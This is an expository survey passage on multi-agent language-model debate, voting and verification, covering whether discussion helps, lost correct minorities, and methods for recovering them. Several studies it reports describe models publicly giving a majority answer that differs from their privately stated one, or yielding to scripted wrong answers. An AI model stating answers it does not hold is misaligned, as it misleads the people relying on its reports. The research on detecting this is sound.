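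In a later experiment with language models, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker language models chose it 76% of the time, compared with 48%. The truthful side usually won, but it had the story to quote from. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the debaters' only advantage was greater ability.

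Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, note that language models acting as judges can favour longer arguments or arguments that appear in a particular position. Multi-agent debate has no separate judge, so each model has to assess the others' arguments. The models' final votes then count equally, however good or bad the arguments behind them were.

### Does the gain come from discussion or from voting?

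Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that under a simple theory of debate, discussion does not change a debater's expected accuracy. In this theory, each debater has a weight for each possible answer, and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the debater adds one unit of weight to an answer for every debater it saw give that answer, including itself.

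Suppose five identical debaters each start with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. Each debater reads all five answers and adds 1 to the matching weight for each. On average three answers are correct, so the weights become 6 and 4 and accuracy stays at 60%. If all five are correct, the weights become 8 and 2 and accuracy rises to 80%. If only one is correct, they become 4 and 6 and accuracy falls to 40%.

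Such gains and losses cancel exactly. Let a debater have weight *a* on the correct answer and *b* on all wrong ones, so that it is right with probability *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). If it reads *n* answers, then on average *np* of them are correct, and its expected probability of being right in the next round is

$$\frac{a+np}{a+b+n}=p$$

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale: its expected next value is always its current value.

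The proof assumes that the debaters a model reads are, on average, as likely to be right as the model itself. This holds when copies of one model all read each other, and Choi and colleagues extend the result to mixed groups by tracking a group-level average. A more important assumption is that every answer a model reads influences it equally. A sound argument then moves a debater no further than a bad guess does, so the theory rules out by assumption the persuasion that debate is supposed to allow. It describes what happens if models respond only to how many others gave each answer.

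Discussion can change the accuracy of the vote even when the debaters' average accuracy stays the same. In the example, a vote among the five debaters is right 68.3% of the time before discussion and 66.7% of the time after one round. The accuracy falls because the debaters have all read the same five answers, so an unlucky first round misleads all of them. If the starting weights are reversed, so that each debater is right 40% of the time, the vote's accuracy rises from 31.7% to 33.3%. Under this theory, discussion sometimes turns a correct minority into a majority, but only by luck.

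Choi and colleagues then compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model. The table shows average accuracy, using whichever debate format scored better for each model.

| Model | Single answer | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% | 67.5% |

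Voting alone did better than every form of debate tested, and longer debates did worse. For Qwen, though, the difference comes entirely from one benchmark of simple arithmetic, where the majority vote was right on 99% of questions before discussion and 76% after two rounds. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen averaged 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with debate. Llama still did about two points better with voting when the arithmetic questions were excluded.

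The arithmetic result also doesn't fit the theory. After three rounds of debate, the vote among five Qwen debaters was right only 67% of the time, compared with 81% for a single answer. The debaters nearly always start with a correct majority, so their vote should stay above the single-answer rate if discussion only adds noise. The discussions seem to have led the models away from correct answers.

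To see how much debate could improve accuracy, Choi and colleagues ran a version that used the answer key. Once a debater gave the correct answer, the program kept that answer in all later rounds. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with about 71% in the ordinary debate. The gap is larger than the accuracy lost through discussion, because the program also preserved lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. But it shows that many debates contained a correct answer that the final vote didn't return.

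### Which models change their answers?

Wu, Li and Li used logic puzzles to track when individual models changed their answers. Each character in a puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Three or four models each propose a role for every character, then discuss the characters one at a time. After each discussion, every model keeps or changes its answer for that character.

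Every model tested finished with the correct role more than 97% of the time when it started in a correct majority. Models that started in a wrong majority usually stayed wrong, though stronger models recovered more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash finished with the correct role in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, compared with 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Some of these wrong majorities may not have faced a correct opponent, since there are three roles and the remaining model could also be wrong.

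Models in the minority were more likely to keep a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. This is better than the reverse, but it may reflect a tendency to repeat the first answer as much as any ability to recognise the right one.

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B answer questions from eight MMLU-Pro subjects independently and then debate for three rounds. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 questions analysed. The first row below gives the share of these disagreements that had ended in a unanimous wrong answer by each round. The second gives the accuracy of a majority vote, averaged across subjects and weighted by their number of questions.

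| | Before discussion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes ending in unanimous error | – | 14.2% | 21.1% | 23.9% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 79.8% | 83.4% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

Accuracy and unanimous error both rose because discussion settled nearly all the disputes, some correctly and some incorrectly. By the third round, the models still disagreed on only 138 questions, and at least 69% of the original disputes had ended in a unanimous correct answer. Law had the highest rate of unanimous error, at 34.8% of disputes, and mathematics the lowest, at 12.1%.

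In some of the 469 disputes that ended in unanimous error, no model started with the right answer, so the 23.9% doesn't measure how often a correct minority was lost. But where a model did hold a correct minority answer, it must have switched to a wrong one. Someone reading only the final answers would see no sign of the dispute.

Much of the 4.5-point rise in accuracy may come from giving the models more attempts, which would make it weaker evidence against Choi and colleagues than it seems. When DeepSeek-R1 reviewed its own answers over the same number of rounds, without seeing any others, its accuracy rose from 76.0% to 83.2% by the same weighting. The full debate among three models scored only about one point higher.

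### Lost minority views in medical systems

Some medical AI systems imitate a meeting of specialists. Models with roles such as radiologist or surgeon give opinions, discuss them, and pass them to another model that writes a conclusion. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested six such systems on 14,400 cases. A separate model audited each step and recorded a "suppressed minority" when a correct minority view appeared but the system kept the majority's wrong answer.

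A correct minority lost in 5.11% of cases. In one, a model in the radiologist's role correctly reported that a scan showed enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. Two other models read them as normal, and the system adopted their answer. The denominator includes cases in which nobody disagreed or no minority was correct, so a correct minority's chance of losing must be higher.

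The rate was below 4% when the systems first combined the opinions and between 17% and 19% in the second and third rounds. Later rounds may not have caused the increase, because cases that the models settle easily often finish early. The auditor also made mistakes. Across all ten types of failure it looked for, medical experts rejected 48 of 200 sampled flags and found six failures among 200 unflagged examples.

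The audit suggests why discussion so often fails to help a correct minority. In 98.42% of cases, at least one later contribution repeated an initial view without re-examining the evidence. Such repetition gives the other models little to respond to except how many models are on each side, the situation Choi and colleagues' theory describes. In 28.76% of cases, the system treated a model's assigned role as a reason to accept its answer, which can help a lone dissenter win whether or not it is correct.

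### Giving in without being persuaded

A model that switches to the majority answer may give a different answer in private. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*. In every round, they asked each model for one answer to share with the group and, in a separate query, another that they promised to keep private. They don't claim that the private answer shows what the model believes.

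Their mathematical account of these discussions has three main quantities. The withholding rate *c* is how often a model whose private answer differs from the majority's states the majority answer anyway. The internalisation rate *a* is how often the private answer then changes to match. The correction rate γ is how much more often models that see disagreement move from wrong to right than from right to wrong. When nearly everyone starts out wrong, voiced dissent wins converts in proportion to (1 − *c*)γ, and conformity removes them in proportion to *ca*. A small correct minority therefore grows only if (1 − *c*)γ is greater than *ca*, which means that *c* has to be below

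$$c^*=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}$$

With γ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, for example, a correct minority can grow as long as models withhold their disagreement less than about 55% of the time. If γ is zero, disagreement leads to the right answer no more often than to the wrong one, and a correct minority has no advantage however openly models disagree. Choi and colleagues get a similar result because they also assume that a correct answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one.

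Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models on problems that divide the evidence among group members, who must pool it to find the answer. The further a group's withholding rate exceeded its own threshold, the less the group gained from discussion. The same pattern appeared on two of three outside benchmarks but was unclear on the third, where models that reconsidered were more likely to move away from the right answer than towards it.

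Forcing four models to state the majority answer whenever they disagreed with it nearly eliminated the gain from discussion, so withholding dissent does cause harm. But forcing them to state their private answers increased the gain only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three already gave nearly the same answers in private and in public, so they had little hidden dissent to reveal.

Models that write out long reasoning withheld disagreement less often, but they more readily changed their private answers to match the majority's. They also tended to share clues that supported their own answers and withhold clues that pointed to the correct one. GPT-4o-mini was worse at using evidence but shared more of the decisive clues, and it gained more from discussion.

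*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked for disagreement inside the models. It used questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, a model has to identify Spain before it can answer Madrid. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted participants gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

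Ni and Zou then used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words the model is disposed to produce. They checked how often the intermediate step, here Spain, ranked among the top 100 words or word pieces in a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity from this rate, so a score of zero means no sign of the original step. They repeated the test with the model's own first answer hidden from it. The scores below are for models that gave in.

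| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score, first answer visible | Score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

All four models still represented the original step in at least one condition while giving the majority's answer. When their first answer was hidden, they couldn't have copied the step from it, so they must have derived it again from the question. When Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the original step, the original answer became the most likely one again in 41% of cases for the smaller of the two Qwen models and 19% for the larger, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated entity. Strengthening the original step had no effect on Gemma or Llama.

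These results don't show that a model privately believes its first answer, because a model may compute an intermediate step without relying on it. A low score is hard to interpret, since scores fell close to zero in three of the models when they were simply instructed to state the wrong answer. The hidden signal also didn't improve voting. When three copies of each model debated freely, a vote based on internal activity after the first round was right 71% of the time for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 76% for a vote on its stated answers. Stated answers were at least as accurate for the other three models too.

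### When one correct member is enough

Human groups also conform, but Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, found that one correct member was usually enough for a group to solve a mathematics problem. They argued that this requires a demonstrable solution. The members must share a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information. The member with the answer must be able and willing to explain it, and the others must be able to recognise that it is right.

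Logic puzzles can meet these conditions. Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave students a well-known problem about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of students working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of groups. Once someone points out that a particular card could break the rule, the others can check for themselves.

Estimates of quantities are different because nobody can prove their number to the rest of the group. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) found in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* that people who saw each other's estimates became more alike without becoming more accurate. Groups also do poorly when the decisive facts are scattered among their members, because people mostly discuss what they all already know.

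A model can check solutions to Wu, Li and Li's puzzles against the characters' statements, and discussion produced much larger gains on these puzzles than in most other studies.

| Characters in the puzzle | Average model, before | Average model, after | Group vote, before | Group vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.3% | 77.1% | 17.3% | 69.3% |
| 6 | 27.1% | 55.6% | 6.0% | 46.7% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 44.9% | 3.3% | 36.0% |

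Before discussion, the group vote was much less accurate than the average member. This can happen when two weaker models outvote a strong one that is often right, and several of the teams combined one strong model with two weaker ones. The improvement after discussion fits the strong model persuading the others. It could also have come from working through the puzzle one character at a time, which gave every model another attempt in small steps. The study did not test a model doing this alone.

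A further analysis, in which Wu, Li and Li had DeepSeek-R1 rate the arguments, supports the view that persuasion depends on the listener. Models that followed highly rated arguments finished with the correct role more than 90% of the time, while most models that didn't were correct less than 55% of the time. In the eight-character puzzles, models finished correct 80% of the time after a good argument from the strong GPT-5 mini and 93% of the time after one from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Wu, Li and Li suggest that weak models can't always tell when a strong model's argument is good. If so, the solution is demonstrable in principle, in Laughlin and Ellis's terms, but not to those models.

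The medical and legal questions in the other studies are harder to settle by argument. A model that remembers a legal rule correctly can state it, but the others can't derive the rule from the question. This may be why disputes in law ended in unanimous error almost three times as often as disputes in mathematics. When members shared the missing clues, Mansuri and colleagues' groups recovered from a wrong majority more often than the theory predicted, because the theory doesn't include the exchange of evidence.

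### Changing how models debate

Some changes to debate reduce the harm from discussion without protecting correct minority answers. Choi and colleagues tested two such rules. One makes a debater keep its answer if it matched the previous round's majority, and the other makes each debater adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. Each raised Qwen's average accuracy after two rounds from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% from voting without debate. Both rules work by keeping the group close to its original majority, so they would not help a correct answer that started in the minority.

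A more direct approach is to encourage dissent. In Mansuri and colleagues' experiments, telling models to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the gain from discussion, while telling them to value group cohesion did the opposite. Switching reasoning off in the same model also increased the gain, because private answers then moved less readily to the majority's. However, a model without reasoning may be less likely to find the right answer itself.

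Showing a model its own first answer can make it more or less likely to give in, depending on the model. In Ni and Zou's experiment, doing so reduced Qwen3.5-4B's rate of giving in from 89% to 8% but raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 71% to 90%. A developer would have to test the effect on the model in question.

In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to decide which other models each debater reads. It measures how similar the debaters' conclusions and reasoning are, and blocks some messages between them. A second program adjusts how randomly each debater writes. With three copies of Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 72.3%, compared with 65.3% for standard debate and 65.2% for a vote without debate. On four question-answering benchmarks, the corresponding figures were 73.7%, 65.5% and 68.2%. The method also used about a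 third as much text as standard debate.

These are the largest improvements among the changes described here, and removing the choice of messages reduced accuracy more than removing any other part. But the training used questions with known answers. The main results also measure accuracy rather than how often correct dissenters kept their answers, so some of the gain may come from better settings for writing answers rather than less conformity.

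Developers can also keep a record of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues recommend that medical systems show clinicians the vote counts, the reasons for dissent and any changes between rounds. This lets someone check a correct minority answer after the models have agreed on another one, though it doesn't make the minority more persuasive.

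## Can a correct minority be recognised without the answer key?

Recording disagreement is useful only if a person or a program can tell when the minority is right. A flip replaces the majority answer with a minority answer. It adds one correct answer if the minority is right, removes one if the majority is right, and leaves the score unchanged if both are wrong. A method therefore raises accuracy only if more than half of the flips that change the score are correct.

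This is hard because the majority is usually right. Suppose that in 100 split votes the minority is right in 25, the majority in 70 and neither in 5. A detector flips 60% of the votes in which the minority is right and 25% of those in which the majority is right. On average it makes 15 correct flips and 17.5 wrong ones, so it loses 2.5 questions per 100 splits, even though it is more than twice as likely to flip a wrong majority as a right one. If the detector flips a share *s* of the votes that it should flip and a share *f* of those that it shouldn't, it helps only if

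$$\frac{s}{f}>\frac{\text{splits where the majority is right}}{\text{splits where the minority is right}}$$

Here the right-hand side is 70/25 = 2.8, and the detector's ratio is 2.4. Reducing its wrong flips from 25% to 20% would turn the loss into a gain of one question per 100 splits. If 40% of all questions produce a split, overall accuracy would rise by 0.4 percentage points.

None of the methods below uses the correct answer to the question it is deciding. But developers trained several of them on other questions with known answers, so those methods still depend on an answer key.

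### Comparing votes with predicted votes

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*, proposed a rule that can pick out a minority answer without an answer key. Each person answers the question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The rule returns the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose share of the votes most exceeds its average predicted share.

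Take the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose 90% of people would answer yes if it were the capital, and 60% would answer yes even if it weren't, because the city is large and famous. People know these two rates, and they consider both cases equally likely before thinking about the question.

Someone who leans towards yes puts the probability that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, and so expects 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people to answer yes. Someone who leans towards no puts it at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 and expects 66% to answer yes. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% answer yes, and the average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73.2%. "Yes" gets fewer votes than people predicted and "no" gets more, so the rule returns "no", which only 40% of people chose.

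The rule works here because every prediction of the yes vote is a weighted average of 60% and 90%. If the true answer is no, the actual yes vote is 60%, below every prediction, and if the true answer is yes, it is 90%, above every prediction. Either way, the correct answer is more popular than people expected.

The rule works only if the people who know the truth also know how common the mistake is. If those who answered no had expected only 30% of people to answer yes, the average prediction would have been 58.8%. Since 60% actually answered yes, "yes" would have been surprisingly popular, and the rule would have returned the wrong answer.

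Besides predictions of the vote, the surprisingly popular rule needs some voters to know something that the majority doesn't. Language models don't seem to meet this condition reliably. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked five open-weight models yes-or-no questions from four benchmarks, 25 times each, and separately asked them to predict the vote. They compared that rule with a majority vote and with three rules that weight answers by stated confidence or predicted popularity. No rule was consistently more accurate than a single answer. The models were better at predicting other models' answers than at identifying the truth.

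On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, the models were right 5.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The opposite of the answer chosen by the surprisingly popular rule was right 80% of the time. Reversing the rule isn't a usable method, though, because the benchmark's builders kept questions that leading models had answered wrongly, so the opposite of a model's usual answer is often right. On the other benchmarks, the reversed rule did no better than chance.

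In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Shuo Liu tested the rule and several variants on 871 code-review items judged by four language models. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, but gave better estimates of how likely an answer was to be right, with calibration error 21% to 32% lower than the vote's.

### Giving more weight to better models

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting: LLM Aggregation by Leveraging Higher-Order Information*, show how the surprisingly popular rule can penalise reliable models. They use the models' answers to many questions to estimate how often one model gives an answer when another does, instead of asking the models for predictions.

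In their example, two models are always right and two guess between two options. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied at two each. Because the reliable models always agree, the rule predicts 2.33 votes for the correct answer and 1.67 for the wrong one. The wrong answer gets more votes than predicted, which makes it surprisingly popular, so the rule picks it. Over all cases, the rule is right 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a vote with random tie-breaks. A version that bases its predictions on the answers the models didn't give is always right in this example, because it rewards agreement between reliable models.

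A more direct approach is to weight each vote by the model's accuracy. If errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the best weight for a model with accuracy *x* on questions with *K* options is

$$\ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. The stronger model therefore outvotes two of the weaker ones, whose combined weight is 1.69. When it disagrees with both, it is right 62% of the time.

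These accuracies can be estimated without known answers by measuring how often the models agree. The 90% model should agree with each 70% model on 66% of questions, and the two 70% models should agree with each other on 58%. Working backwards from these rates gives accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%. It also gives a second solution, 10%, 30% and 30%, because models that are usually wrong can agree as often as models that are usually right. Ai and colleagues rule out the second solution by assuming that every model does at least as well as guessing.

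Shared mistakes can also make these estimates badly wrong. Suppose the two weaker models keep their 70% accuracy but share enough errors to agree on 80% of questions. The same calculation now estimates their accuracy at 89% and the stronger model's at 71%. It would give the weaker models more weight than the stronger one because they share mistakes.

The method still worked on real data. Ai and colleagues combined the answers of four models, including GPT-4o and Phi-4, using weights estimated from the models' agreement. The weighted vote was 73.7% accurate on UltraFeedback, which compares pairs of responses, against 72.2% for a majority vote. On MMLU it was 90.4% accurate against 89.3%, although the best single model reached 91.0%. The weighted vote beat the majority vote in 47 of 48 combinations of models and datasets.

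These weights help recognise a correct minority that includes a better model. They can't help with repeated samples from one model, since every sample gets the same weight. Under the same assumptions, the ordinary vote is the best possible rule when all voters are equally accurate.

### Looking for warning signs in a debate

He et al., who found the lone model right in a quarter of split debates, trained a program to decide which votes to flip. The program combines many small decision trees and uses 22 features of each debate. Ten describe how the models behaved, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments and how often other models endorsed its reasoning. Four describe the voting, and eight are GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments, made without seeing the correct answer.

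The program was trained on four fifths of the splits and tested on the rest, in rotation, until it had made a prediction for every split. It made 39 correct flips and nine wrong ones (81.2% correct), which raised accuracy over all 1,754 questions by 1.71 points.

| Benchmark | Correct minorities | Correct flips | Wrong flips | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 16 | 11 | 0 | 8.03 |
| ARC-Challenge | 14 | 5 | 0 | 5.21 |
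| TruthfulQA | 21 | 3 | 0 | 1.43 |
| MMLU-STEM | 49 | 16 | 7 | 1.24 |
| CommonsenseQA | 54 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |
| WinoGrande | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

The reported gains are probably too high. The program estimates the probability that the minority is right and flips the vote if this exceeds a threshold. For each benchmark, He and colleagues tried 91 thresholds and kept the one with the largest gain, subject to a limit on wrong flips. They then reported the gain on the same predictions they had used to choose the threshold. A high enough threshold flips almost nothing, so a search like this will rarely produce a loss, which makes the gains on all six benchmarks weaker evidence than they seem.

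With a single threshold for all the benchmarks, the gain was at most 1.08 points, but it was positive at every threshold from 0.61 to 0.95. That is better evidence that the program detects something real. The program also doesn't depend heavily on GPT-4o's ratings, since removing them reduced the main result only from 1.71 to 1.43 points.

The program worked best on arithmetic, where a dissenting model can point to a specific mistake. It recovered 11 of the 16 correct minorities on GSM8K but only 3 of the 54 on CommonsenseQA. The minority was right in nearly half of the CommonsenseQA splits, so choosing the minority answer every time would have caused a net loss of at most seven questions. It would have produced a net gain if both sides were wrong in more than seven splits.

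For comparison, He and colleagues had GPT-4o read the debates and choose an answer directly. It recovered more correct minorities, 70 of the 175, but flipped to a wrong answer 94 times, for a net loss of 1.37 points. They attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the program could decline to flip when its confidence was low, while GPT-4o had no such threshold. They also count all 94 flips as losses, even if the majority was wrong too. If the majority was wrong in about a quarter of them, GPT-4o would have broken even.

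### Comparing the reasoning behind each answer

A judge that reads several long solutions may be swayed by how many agree. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentAuditor, a system that compares solutions only where they diverge. It splits each solution into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, producing a tree in which solutions share a branch until their reasoning differs. At each fork, a language model sees the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then chooses the branch with the better-supported reasoning.

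In one word problem, the majority's solutions followed a plausible plan but contained mistakes in individual steps. One mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes, and another added a person called Kate who wasn't in the problem. The auditor rejected both and chose the correct minority answer.

Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on forks where one branch led to the known answer and the other didn't. The examples included both correct majorities and correct minorities, so that the auditor couldn't rely on the number of votes. The researchers then measured each method's accuracy when the majority was right and when only a minority was.

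| Problems | Majority vote | Model judges whole solutions | Model solves the problem again | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, majority right | 100% | 89.60% | 76.87% | 97.28% |
| GSM8K, minority right | 0% | 6.70% | 34.65% | 65.35% |
| AMC, majority right | 100% | 83.33% | 75.00% | 91.67% |
| AMC, minority right | 0% | 72.73% | 3.64% | 81.82% |

On GSM8K, AgentAuditor loses 2.72% of correct majorities and recovers 65.35% of correct minorities, so it raises accuracy if there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. The ordinary judge loses 10.4% and recovers 6.7%, so it would help only if correct minorities outnumbered correct majorities by about three to two. On AMC problems, the judge recovers nearly as many correct minorities as AgentAuditor but loses twice as many correct majorities.

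AgentAuditor scored about 3.2 points higher than voting on average across four benchmarks and four ways of organising the models. But the models were small, and the stronger ones gained less. On GSM8K, the weakest model gained 3.3 to 4.1 points and the strongest gained 0.4 to 0.7. Stronger models leave fewer correct minorities to recover. The method can also do little if none of the solutions is correct or if they all follow nearly the same reasoning.

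In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, to read eight solutions and write its own final answer. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers. The table shows results for solutions written by Qwen3-1.7B before this training. The reward model, AceMath-72B, picked the solution it scored highest. HMMT, like AIME, is a mathematics competition, and each set has 30 problems.

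| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 50.91% | 35.68% | 22.45% | 22.84% |
| Majority vote | 67.92% | 45.89% | 29.01% | 26.72% |
| Reward model's top choice | 56.64% | 40.35% | 29.58% | 21.99% |
| Trained aggregator | 70.69% | 50.00% | 33.34% | 32.07% |
| Coverage | 76.48% | 61.38% | 36.67% | 44.27% |

On AIME 2025, the aggregator scored 4.1 points higher than voting, closing about a quarter of the 15.5-point gap between voting and coverage. The gains were largest when the most common answer had few of the eight votes, and the aggregator did about as well as voting when that answer had many.

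The aggregator can also solve a problem itself, so not all of this gain comes from recognising correct minorities. When it read solutions that Qwen had written with its reasoning mode off, it scored 17.03% on HMMT 2024, while coverage was 16.09%. Choosing among the eight solutions could not have raised accuracy above coverage, so the aggregator probably found some correct answers that none of them contained.

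The training examples also had to include correct majorities. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on cases where the majority was wrong, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 64.22%, below the 67.92% from voting. Adding one case with a correct majority for every two with a wrong one raised it to 70.69%. They explain that a model trained only on hard cases rarely earns a reward. It may also learn to distrust majorities too much, since following the majority would never have earned it a reward.

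Reward models did worse than voting when the solutions were written with reasoning switched on. Zhao and colleagues tested AceMath reward models of two sizes, using them both to pick the best solution and to weight the votes. Across two Qwen models and four competitions, the reward models beat a plain vote in only one of 32 comparisons. With reasoning switched off, they beat it in 14 of 16. The majority was right on only 7% to 18% of problems in that setting, so overruling it could lose few correct answers. An equally inaccurate reward model loses many more when the majority is usually right.

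In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) compare the reasoning in a model's solutions without using known answers. They drew 128 solutions per question from Qwen3-1.7B and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group voted for its most common answer. A group kept more of its vote the more its eight answers agreed, and passed the rest to groups with similar written reasoning. On 8,099 MMLU-Pro questions where the groups disagreed substantially, this method was right and the ordinary vote wrong 366 times, while the reverse happened 185 times, a net gain of 2.24 percentage points in accuracy.

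Much of this gain could come from a weak baseline, which counted one vote per group and treated every tie as an error. Suppose nine groups each give answer A four times, B three times and another answer once, while seven groups give B all eight times. A wins the group vote by nine to seven, but B has 83 of the 128 individual answers and A has only 36, so B would also win a simple vote over all 128. Sakai and colleagues found that the whole improvement came from how much of its vote each group kept, which restores information about the size of each group's majority. A vote over all the individual answers would be a better comparison.

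They also asked the model to rate the probability that its answers were true. These ratings did slightly worse than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Bahuguna's confidence signals also failed to pick out correct answers, so a model's confidence in its minority answer is a poor reason to overturn a majority vote.

### Checking the answer directly

For some questions, a program can test an answer without comparing it with any others. It can substitute a proposed solution into an equation, run code on test cases or check each step of a formal proof. The number of votes then does not matter, and one correct output in a thousand is enough.

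The Jacobian conjecture is a recent example from mathematics. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from the polynomials' derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. For example, the map from (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has determinant 1, and subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes it.

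In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discusses a counterexample, found with Anthropic's model Fable, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Checking it involves calculating the determinant, confirming that it is constant, and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place. The map then has no inverse, because an inverse would have to return both points from a single input. Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

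If 999 outputs had argued that the conjecture was true and one had contained this counterexample, a vote would have discarded the counterexample, though a short calculation would have confirmed it. But if every proposed counterexample had failed, the conjecture could still have been false, since only a proof can show that a statement like this is true.

A proof checker can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question, because the checker can correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement.

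### When the verifier makes mistakes

Most verifiers are less reliable than a proof checker. Tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive, and language models acting as judges can accept a persuasive mistake. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates how often a system is right when it picks at random among the outputs a verifier accepts. As the number of samples grows, its chance of being right approaches, but can't exceed, the share of accepted outputs that are correct.

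This is a serious limit for rare correct answers. The table below shows the share of accepted outputs that are correct, assuming the verifier accepts 95% of correct outputs.

| Correct outputs | Accepts 5% of wrong outputs | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% | 49% |

To recover a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples, a verifier must accept fewer than about one in a thousand wrong outputs, or most of the outputs it accepts will be wrong.

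Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on MATH-500 solutions by Llama-3.1-70B. A third of the 11,015 wrong solutions were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A single randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of wrong solutions and 93.1% of correct ones. Taking the majority of nine such verdicts raised these rates to 53.4% and 95.5%, and barely changed the accuracy of the final answer.

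On GPQA, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong solutions by a quarter. With 64 solutions per question, it raised the accuracy of the final answer by 4.8 points. The judges' mistakes were evidently less alike on GPQA, but one could learn this only by first testing the judges on questions with known answers.

Even running code against tests can become a less reliable check as models improve. Iyengar compared the original tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with a more thorough set. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stronger models' mistakes probably tend to involve unusual inputs that the original tests don't cover. A developer who measures a verifier's error rate on one model therefore can't assume the rate will be the same on the next.

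Verifiers can also reject correct work. When a software agent made one attempt to fix each bug, adding a model to check its patches reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct patches and there was no other attempt to use instead. A strict check became useful when the agent made more attempts per bug.

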